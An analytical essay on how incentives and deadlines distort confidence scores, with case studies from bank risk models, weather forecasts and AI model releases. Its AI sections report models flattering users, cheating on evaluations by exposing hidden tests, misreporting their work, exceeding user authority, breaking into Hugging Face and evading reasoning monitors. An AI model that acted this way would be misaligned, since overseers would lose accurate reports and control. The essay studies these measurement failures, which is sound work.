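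Agents can be far too confident on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their runs stated a mean confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. At the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. At both points, ECE was almost exactly the difference between mean confidence and the success rate, so scores were too high across practically the whole range. An operator who used the halfway score to decide which runs to stop would let most of the failing ones continue.

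Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a second version of their model to write a marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A small classifier then decided whether to look up more evidence. Together, they caught 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), while the untrained model caught 15%. The test covered factual questions, and the researchers caution that coding and agent tasks may need several markers for different kinds of failure.

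*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead fits a separate calibrator to the record of a whole run, using features such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed during the run. It reports that the calibrator improves both calibration and discrimination on new tasks without retraining. Fitting it still takes finished runs with known outcomes, and each run requires model calls, tool use and a person to judge whether it succeeded.

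## How deadlines, targets and incentives distort reported confidence

Training on correctness alone leaves a model overconfident because it penalizes a confident error no more than a tentative one. People who run automated systems can face similarly lopsided incentives. A manager may count the invoices that went through without review each week, while nobody traces a wrong entry back to the team that released it. Solozobov does not measure metric erosion, so support for the claim that such pressure degrades quality measures has to come from reasoning about incentives and from other fields, such as banking, where researchers have compared stated probabilities with outcomes.

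### The argument from pressure

The argument has four steps:

1. A score or test result decides whether a system may act, or whether a new version may go live.
2. The people who can change the score, the threshold or the test also bear the cost when the answer is no.
3. The harm from a wrong yes comes later, and much of it falls on others.
4. Scores, thresholds and tests therefore move towards yes.

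Suppose the finance director tells the invoice team to cut the cost of review by the end of the quarter. The clerk has been checking the 400 entries with a score of 0.6, at a cost of 1 each. If the team lowers the threshold from 0.889 to 0.6, these entries skip review and the team saves 400. But 160 of them are wrong, and at 9 each they cost the company 1,440. Those costs appear months later, in disputes with suppliers that another department has to settle.

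In this version, the score of 0.6 is still calibrated, and only the threshold is no longer justified. The team could instead fit a "correction" that turns 0.6 into 0.9. The same entries would go out, but the score would be false as well, which is calibration loss. This would be harder to spot, because the dashboard would still show a threshold of 0.889.

Each step in the argument that incentives distort reported confidence is open to objection. Many systems display scores that nobody acts on, and the argument gives no reason to expect distortion in those. Researchers can therefore test it by comparing scores that have consequences with scores for the same quantity that have none.

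A more serious objection is that organisations often separate the people who want approval from those who check the score. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies German banks whose own risk models determine how much capital they must hold. A supervisor had to approve every model. Banks had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years, and had to validate it each year afterwards. The approved models still understated risk. Many banks ran more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor who depends on the bank's own estimates can hardly detect a slight bias in each. The understatement was smaller for borrowers with an outside credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that separation works better when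 the checker has an independent measurement.

A team that has to repair its own wrong entries the next morning has good reason to want accurate scores. Regulators can add penalties, but a penalty has to outweigh the immediate gain from misreporting. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes a penalty that may be too small. Banks report their value at risk (VaR), the loss that their trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. To set the capital requirement, the rules scale this one-day figure up to ten days and multiply the result by three. If daily losses exceed the reported figure too often within a year, the multiplier rises, to a maximum of four. A bank whose true ten-day figure is 100 should hold 300. If its reports imply only 80, it holds 240 now and at most 320 later. It therefore holds 60 less than an accurate bank today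 and risks having to hold 20 more later, when capital may be easier to raise. It also risks closer scrutiny and, in extreme cases, a ban on using its own model.

Incentives can push scores towards "no" as well as "yes". Someone who expects blame for a missed danger, but none for a false alarm, has reason to overstate risk. Scores therefore move towards the answer that harms the people who control them least. That answer is often "yes" in a business with a deadline, but it depends on who bears the consequences of each kind of mistake.

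### How honest teams get inflated scores

Deadlines can distort reported confidence even when nobody lies. Suppose a new version of the invoice model must get at least 90% of a test sample right to pass, but its true accuracy is 88%. On a sample of 900 invoices, it has about a 3% chance of passing. If a deadline leaves time to check only 225, that chance rises to about 18%.

A short test also fails sound versions more often, but these errors don't offset the false passes, because the team ships after a pass but responds to a fail by looking for a fault in the test and running it again. If a deficient version passes 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts.

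Repeated attempts also make a pass less informative. Suppose half of the versions tested are sound, and that sound versions pass 90% of the time and deficient ones 20%. A pass on a single attempt raises the probability that a version is sound from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the team allows up to five attempts and records only "passed", nearly every sound version passes, but so do 67% of the deficient ones, and the probability that a passing version is sound is only 60%. Recording the number of attempts would restore the lost information. A version that fails four times and passes on the fifth attempt is almost certainly deficient, because a sound one would fail four times in a row only once in 10,000 cases.

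This calculation assumes nothing changes between attempts. If the team finds and fixes a real fault after each failure, a later pass can reflect a better model. In practice, a real improvement is hard to tell from a lucky pass, because a team that makes a small change before every attempt can sincerely believe the change made the difference.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if nobody repeats a test. Suppose a team trains five versions that each get 90% of invoices right, and tests each on its own sample of 225. Each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of five independent normal draws is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring version scores about 92.3%, which overstates its accuracy by 2.3 points. With two versions the overstatement is 1.1 points, and with twenty it is 3.7.

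Testing all the versions on the same invoices reduces the bias, because an easy sample then raises every score. If the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement with five versions falls to about 1.6 points. Picking the winner is reasonable when the versions really differ, but it is a mistake to report its score as the accuracy to expect in production. If the versions' true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner is on average 1.6 points better than a typical version, and its score overstates its accuracy by another 1.6.

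Checking can also be one-sided. In the audit of 1,000 entries, the clerk marked 280 as wrong. The team re-examined these and found that 28 were right, because the clerk had misread the invoice. Measured accuracy rose from 72% to 74.8%, and each correction was valid. But nobody re-examined the 720 entries that the clerk had marked as right. If the clerk missed an error in 4% of those, about 29 should have been marked wrong, and accuracy is still about 72%.

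### Goodhart's law and three accounts from safety research

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. By this principle, now called Goodhart's law, a quality metric should become less closely linked to outcomes after it becomes a target. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues describe how European banks responded to a regulatory capital exercise in 2011. The banks substantially raised their reported regulatory capital by reducing the deductions that the rules require, without a matching increase in book equity and without lowering their risk. The extent varied widely between countries, which the researchers take as a sign that some national authorities let their banks do it.

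Solozobov bases the idea that evidence decays in operation on three other accounts from research on accidents and everyday work. None of them depends on there being a target.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but as the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. A quality threshold can slip in the same way, in small steps, after exceptions that cause no visible harm. A company might release a version that scored 89% against a pass mark of 90%. If nobody complains, it can cite that exception as a precedent for releasing the next version at 88%.

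Scott Snook introduced the term "practical drift" in his study of a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. He describes how separate units gradually replace written procedures with practices that suit their own work. The differences stay hidden until the units have to rely on each other. If the same happens with a metric, teams will come to use one name for different quantities. The audit team might leave out handwritten invoices because they take too long to check, while the team that sets the threshold assumes that the audit covers everything. Each team's own figures would be consistent, but the threshold would be based on an accuracy figure that does not apply to handwritten invoices.

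Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguishes work-as-imagined, the work as managers and designers picture it, from work-as-done, the work people actually do. The two can differ from the start, because people have to adjust any procedure to the conditions they face. The designer of a log might assume that "reviewed" means a clerk compared the entry with the invoice, but a clerk with 400 entries to clear before five o'clock may only glance at the total. The field is then filled in from the first day, but it never measures what the designer intended.

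These differences suggest what an investigator could look for. A Goodhart effect should begin when somebody attaches a consequence to the metric. Normalisation should leave a record of exceptions, and practical drift should appear as a disagreement between teams' definitions. A gap between imagined and actual work may have no starting date. Accident histories are weak evidence of how often any of this does harm, because they start from accidents and rarely cover organisations that drifted in the same way without having one.

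### Default estimates that set a bank's capital

The study of German banks comes closest to an experiment. A default probability is a confidence score for the prediction that a borrower will fail to meet its obligations within a year. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, a bank could hold capital at fixed rates or set the amount using default estimates from its own models, where a lower estimate meant less capital. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample chose the model-based method, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

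Those 45 banks switched gradually because supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank could report default probabilities for both approved and unapproved portfolios, but only the estimates for approved portfolios set its capital. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks that lent to the same firm in the same year when only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, because a firm's default probability does not depend on the terms of a loan.

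Banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower where they determined required capital. At the median default probability of 0.38%, a gap of that size changes required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The result held when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year, so it does not simply reflect some banks being more optimistic than others.

Banks first switched the portfolios whose models performed well and had the most data. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in an earlier draft of the study, argue that this should have made the early estimates better than the later ones, which would bias the results against their finding. Approved and unapproved models may still have differed in some other way, so the researchers also checked whether the understatement grew with the reward for it, and found that it did. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers,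 so a small cut in their estimated default probabilities saves the most capital, and actual defaults exceeded the estimates by the most for these borrowers. Reported probabilities were also lower at banks that were short of capital and at banks with a larger share of loans on their balance sheets.

Interest rates suggest that the banks had better information than they reported. They charged more on the loans whose default probabilities they understated, and these rates predicted defaults better than the reported probabilities did. A bank might also charge more because it faces little competition, as the 2015 draft notes, so the rates alone would not prove that the banks knew more than they reported.

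Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when they moved to the new rules, so nobody seems to have gone back and lowered them. The gap between estimated and actual default rates came mainly from new loans. In 2009, actual default rates exceeded the estimates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. In 2010, the difference was about 1 point. Behn and colleagues call this "akin to Goodhart's law" and say their paper is not about outright fraud.

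The poor estimates on new loans could arise even if no bank adjusted its estimates. When a model underestimates a firm's risk, a loan to that firm requires less capital than it should, which makes the loan more profitable. A bank that looks for profitable loans will therefore lend more to firms whose risk its model underestimates. This would not explain the gap between two banks' estimates for the same firm.

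In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Behn and colleagues also estimate that required capital on the model-based loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if it had been based on actual default rates instead of the reported probabilities. This increase is several times what the same-firm comparison implies at the median, so it probably includes causes other than the incentive, such as differences in which firms the portfolios contained. The 22% to 29% gap is the better estimate of the incentive's effect.

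### Trading losses when capital is short

Begley and colleagues studied the trading portfolios of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Value at risk is convenient for studying reported confidence because anyone can check it against later losses. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% value-at-risk figure on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days.

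| Period | Average breaches per bank and quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The banks overstated their risk in calm years and badly understated it during the financial crisis, so the figures look almost perfectly calibrated over the whole period. Market turmoil alone could explain the crisis figures, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall average.

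Greater risk-taking cannot easily explain the extra breaches, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and losses should still exceed it on one day in 100. Begley and colleagues estimate that the extra breaches correspond to a reported VaR about 20% too low. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, a VaR 20% too low is exceeded on 3.1% of days, which is about two breaches per quarter, or 1.35 more than expected.

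The main rival explanation is that a bank's model fails at the same time as the bank loses money. A bank that misjudged mortgage securities in 2008 would have had less equity and more breaches without trying to save capital. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a feature of the penalty rules. Banks with up to four breaches in a year face no special scrutiny, while those with five to nine have to defend their model and hold more capital. A bank that already expects to reach five has less to lose from further breaches. Banks in that position averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks that could still expect to stay below five.

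This comparison is less convincing than it looks. The group that expected to cross the line has only 24 observations, against 392 in the other. Past breaches are also a sign of a bad model, which will keep producing breaches whatever its owner wants. The researchers assume that model quality does not jump exactly at the line, and they find a similar gap, 2.48 against 0.50, when they keep only the banks closer to it. Even in that range, though, a bank with seven recent breaches probably has a worse model than one with two.

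Other evidence suggests how a bank could lower its reported risk while following the rules. Reported VaR should rise after markets have been volatile, and Begley and colleagues found that it rose less at banks with little equity. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low equity tend to choose less conservative modelling methods. The simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data all affect the reported risk, and a bank can defend its choice of each on technical grounds.

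Banks overstated risk in calm years, which shows that pressure can also work in the opposite direction. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks with few breaches reported cautiously to avoid the extra scrutiny that comes with a fifth breach. If that is right, the same rule led banks to overstate risk when capital was plentiful and understate it when capital was scarce. The reported figures were then least accurate in the crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

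### Rain forecasts and the forecaster's tool

Incentives might also distort commercial weather forecasts. Viewers who get soaked after a forecast of 5% are likely to complain more than those who carry an umbrella for nothing, so a company that depends on its audience has a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations, covering 14 months from November 2004, with the actual weather. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Overall, the same-day probabilities were 5.2 percentage points too high, rising to 8.6 points from April to September.

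That pattern fits the commercial explanation, but Bickel and Kim neither proposed nor tested that explanation. After working with a meteorologist at the company, they traced the errors to its forecasting procedure. Forecasters adjusted the probability of rain indirectly, by changing a verbal description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new wording. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the software seems to have treated all the low values as nearly equivalent.

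The long-range forecasts had a different fault, in that they avoided a 50% chance of rain for no obvious commercial reason. This came from the computer, since forecasters rarely adjusted anything more than six days ahead. For the eighth day ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times.

A comparison with a public forecaster would help to separate the effect of motive from that of method. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) analysed almost 13 million later forecasts from the public National Weather Service and two commercial providers. The table gives the average error of next-day forecasts in percentage points, where a positive number means that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

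| Provider | October–March | April–September |
|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service (public) | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| The Weather Channel (commercial) | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| CustomWeather (commercial) | −3.0 | −6.4 |

CustomWeather is also a commercial forecaster, but it understated the chance of rain by more than the public service did. It sells forecasts to other businesses, so it may face different complaints, and the later study leaves out same-day forecasts, where The Weather Channel's bias had been largest. The data give little support to the idea that commercial pressure generally leads companies to exaggerate the chance of rain, though they do not rule out a commercial motive at The Weather Channel.

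Part of the National Weather Service's error may come from how Bickel and colleagues read its website. The site does not display a 0% chance of rain and seldom displays 10%, so they counted every blank as 0%. Some of those blanks probably stood for a small chance of rain, which would make the forecasts look drier than the forecasters intended.

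## Quality evidence under a release deadline at AI companies

An AI company about to release a model is like a bank that estimates its own risk, because its own test results affect whether it can do something profitable. But the evidence about AI companies is weaker than the evidence about banks. It consists of individual cases, mostly described by the companies themselves, and includes nothing like the comparison of two German banks lending to the same firm.

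### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release.

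| Indicator | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some found it slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

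The figures for the update were favourable, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI then judged the model in the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please users will get good ratings from them, so the fault would have looked like an improvement. A longer trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI reports that this change and others had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

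Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted automated tests and user trials over its testers' doubts. That is persuasive in hindsight, but testers probably have doubts about sound updates too. Suppose that one update in ten is faulty, and that testers have doubts about 90% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. The chance that an update they doubt is faulty is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. Holding the update back would be right if a faulty release did more than four times as much harm as a delay. That seems likely, given the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to show how often its testers' doubts were justified.

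The full release exposed the problem within two days. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Its researchers were already working on related issues, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not use that work. OpenAI does not mention a deadline.

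### Degraded Claude responses in 2025 and 2026

Quality can also fall after a release even if nobody has changed the model. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run the Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | What happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
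| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | At first 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, then 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Tokens that should have been rare got high probabilities | Three models on Anthropic's own service |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | One model confirmed, two more suspected |

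Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, and tried out changes on small groups first, but none of these revealed the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The users' complaints were the best evidence available, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback.

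A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose that Claude normally gets 80% of tasks right and that the routing error lowers this by 20 points for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 points. An evaluator would have to check about 250,000 random live requests before that drop equalled two standard errors. In the worst hour, the drop would be 3.2 points, and about 625 requests would be enough. But an evaluation on a correctly configured test server would show no drop, however many requests it included. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

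The average also did not show how unevenly the harm was spread. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic denies that it ever lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the problems entirely to the bugs. But its measures for handling load contributed to them. The routing error spread from 0.8% to 16% of requests after a routine change in how the company distributed work among servers. The compiler fault affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which Anthropic had used because the exact method was too slow. During the investigation, engineers found that the exact method no longer slowed the model as much, so they switched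 to it.

The output corruption put Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers by giving those tokens a high probability. A confidence score calculated from token probabilities could therefore have been high for exactly the words that were wrong.

A second set of complaints, in spring 2026, had causes more closely related to operational pressure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Two were meant to reduce delays, and the third was meant to shorten answers.

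On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its internal tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay. The tests correctly showed the direction of the change, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It told users about the change and let them choose the higher setting, though most kept the default. It reversed the decision on 7 April. This is the clearest case in either account of a company knowingly giving up some quality for speed.

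The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

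The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

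The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although a drop in one evaluation out of many can be a coincidence. Withdrawing one instruction was also easy, so there was little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

### Reports of shortened safety tests

Press reports claim more directly that companies have cut testing time to release models sooner. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to check new models for dangerous capabilities, compared with several months in the past. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it tested its models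 thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

The report and the reply can both be true. Automation speeds up tests whose questions are already known, but it helps less in finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 hours of expert use. Ten testers working eight hours a day have a 33% chance of seeing it in five days and a 99% chance in 60. This is a good argument for longer testing, provided the testers recognise the behaviour when it appears.

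In the cases the companies describe, more time alone would often not have helped. The instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of tests, and the evaluation that exposed the problem could have been run in the first week. OpenAI's user trial measured approval, which was high. More time in limited use might, however, have exposed the deleted reasoning, since some users would have come back to an idle session. Anthropic now promises such waiting periods for changes that might reduce intelligence, along with broader evaluations and gradual releases. Proposals for minimum testing periods follow similar reasoning, but those periods would do little good if the tests measured the wrong thing.

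None of this rules out time pressure. A company writing about its own mistake has less reason to mention a rushed schedule than a technical fault, so its silence about deadlines is weak evidence that there were none. A deadline can also make testing narrow, because a team with little time runs the evaluations it already has.

The published cases are a selected sample. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts after many users had complained, and they had no such reason to write about declines that nobody noticed or hurried releases that went well. The cases can therefore show how quality evidence fails, but not how often, or whether it fails more often under a deadline.

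### Measures that fail without a rushed decision

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests determine whether the change solves the problem. Companies have often quoted the share of problems solved when announcing new models. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after software developers had screened the problems.

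In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve in a 500-problem benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that reject some correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 84% if the tests rejected its solutions to all 82. The 59.4% rate can't be assumed for the other 362 problems, because problems that good models keep failing are more likely to have faulty tests.

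OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores, whereas faulty tests lower them. A rise from 80% to 85% could mean that a model programs better, or that it remembers the particular form of answer that a faulty test accepts. The benchmark had not changed, but the models had improved so much that errors in the tests accounted for a large part of the remaining differences between them. OpenAI concluded that the score was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

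A measure can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. For example, it hid code in trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its result, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

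| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimates can differ this much because each is the task length at which a curve of success rate crosses 50%, and that curve can be shallow. If the success rate fell by only 5 percentage points each time task length doubled, a more lenient rule that raised it by 20 points at every length would move the crossing point by four doublings, from 11.3 hours to 181 hours. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours also extend the curve well beyond the data, since the longest tasks in the set take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

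Each rule for scoring cheating measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does when it has to work within the task's rules, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill for an answer it got by cheating. Excluding it skews the set of tasks by removing those on which the model cheated, and left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three rules count undetected cheating as success.

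METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable when a measure is unreliable, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on figures from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

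### Releases that OpenAI held back

Deadlines do not always prevail over quality evidence, as OpenAI has both delayed and cancelled releases because of test results. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, a week before the planned date. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that this was the second delay, and that chief executive Sam Altman wanted more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Caution matters more for such a model because a company cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update.

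In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests did not settle whether its upcoming Astra model had reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in the company's risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company treated the inconclusive result as a sign of possible danger rather than as permission to continue.

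OpenAI had also paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and reports that it restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements. Because these pauses followed a break-in, they are weaker evidence of how the company responds to a warning from tests alone.

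The strongest counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September because internal tests showed that the model misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor and was more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

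Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing. These gains may be connected to the model's failures, because a model that pushes past obstacles can also push past limits on what it may do. A company that measured only completed tasks would have seen progress. OpenAI separately tested whether the model stayed within limits and reported honestly, and it blocked the release because of the results. In April 2025, it had no test for sycophancy and only the testers' impressions to set against good figures.

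OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure when it made the announcement. Its annual developer conference was about to begin, and Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same day. But there was also pressure against a release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists a coming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a request by Florida's attorney general that a court stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident caused by a model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually damaging. The case shows that a company under deadline pressure will sometimes hold back a model, but not what OpenAI would have done with the same test results under less scrutiny.

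Outsiders also cannot judge how demanding the standard was or how badly the model failed it. The press accounts of the decision rely largely on one *Wall Street Journal* report and contain no scores or pass marks.

OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a plan to find the cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This repair is sensible, but it can weaken the evidence of the next version's quality. If the training exercises closely resemble the tests, a model can improve more on the tests than in ordinary use. New test cases not used in training would give a fairer result.

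OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a further pause and had cut off the systems' internet access.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled GPT-6.1, so it may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but it went on sale with a measured weakness in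 the same area.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does in use, so an unchanged score can hide a decline. Nobody has measured how much this recognition improves the scores, so the evidence does not establish thezvi's claim that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. METR raised a related concern in June. It took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI could still detect such problems, and warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might have learned to avoid detection.

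## Detecting calibration loss once outcomes are known, and correcting it

Once a system is in use, the outcomes of its decisions show whether its scores are still calibrated. The simplest monitor compares the average score with the accuracy in each score bin, as a reliability diagram does. It uses a moving window, such as the last three months, so that new outcomes replace old ones.

Even this simple comparison needs a lot of data. In a bin where every score is 0.9, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), or 0.3/√n, for n outcomes. With 144 outcomes the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points equals two standard errors.

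| Score in the bin | Gap to detect | Outcomes before the gap equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 points | 36 |
| 0.9 | 5 points | 144 |
| 0.9 | 2 points | 900 |
| 0.6 | 5 points | 384 |
| 0.99 | 1 point | 396 |

These numbers are minimums. If accuracy in the 0.9 bin has fallen to 0.85, a monitor with 144 outcomes and an alarm at two standard errors will miss the fall about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Catching the fall 80% of the time takes about 320 outcomes, or 16 weeks of audits if the invoice company's clerk checks 20 entries a week from that bin.

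A long window also reacts slowly because it mixes old outcomes with new ones. After a sudden fall of 10 points, the window shows a gap of only 5 points when half of its outcomes date from after the fall. A short window reacts sooner but is noisier. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) handles this trade-off by adjusting the window's length as outcomes arrive.

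### False alarms from repeated checks

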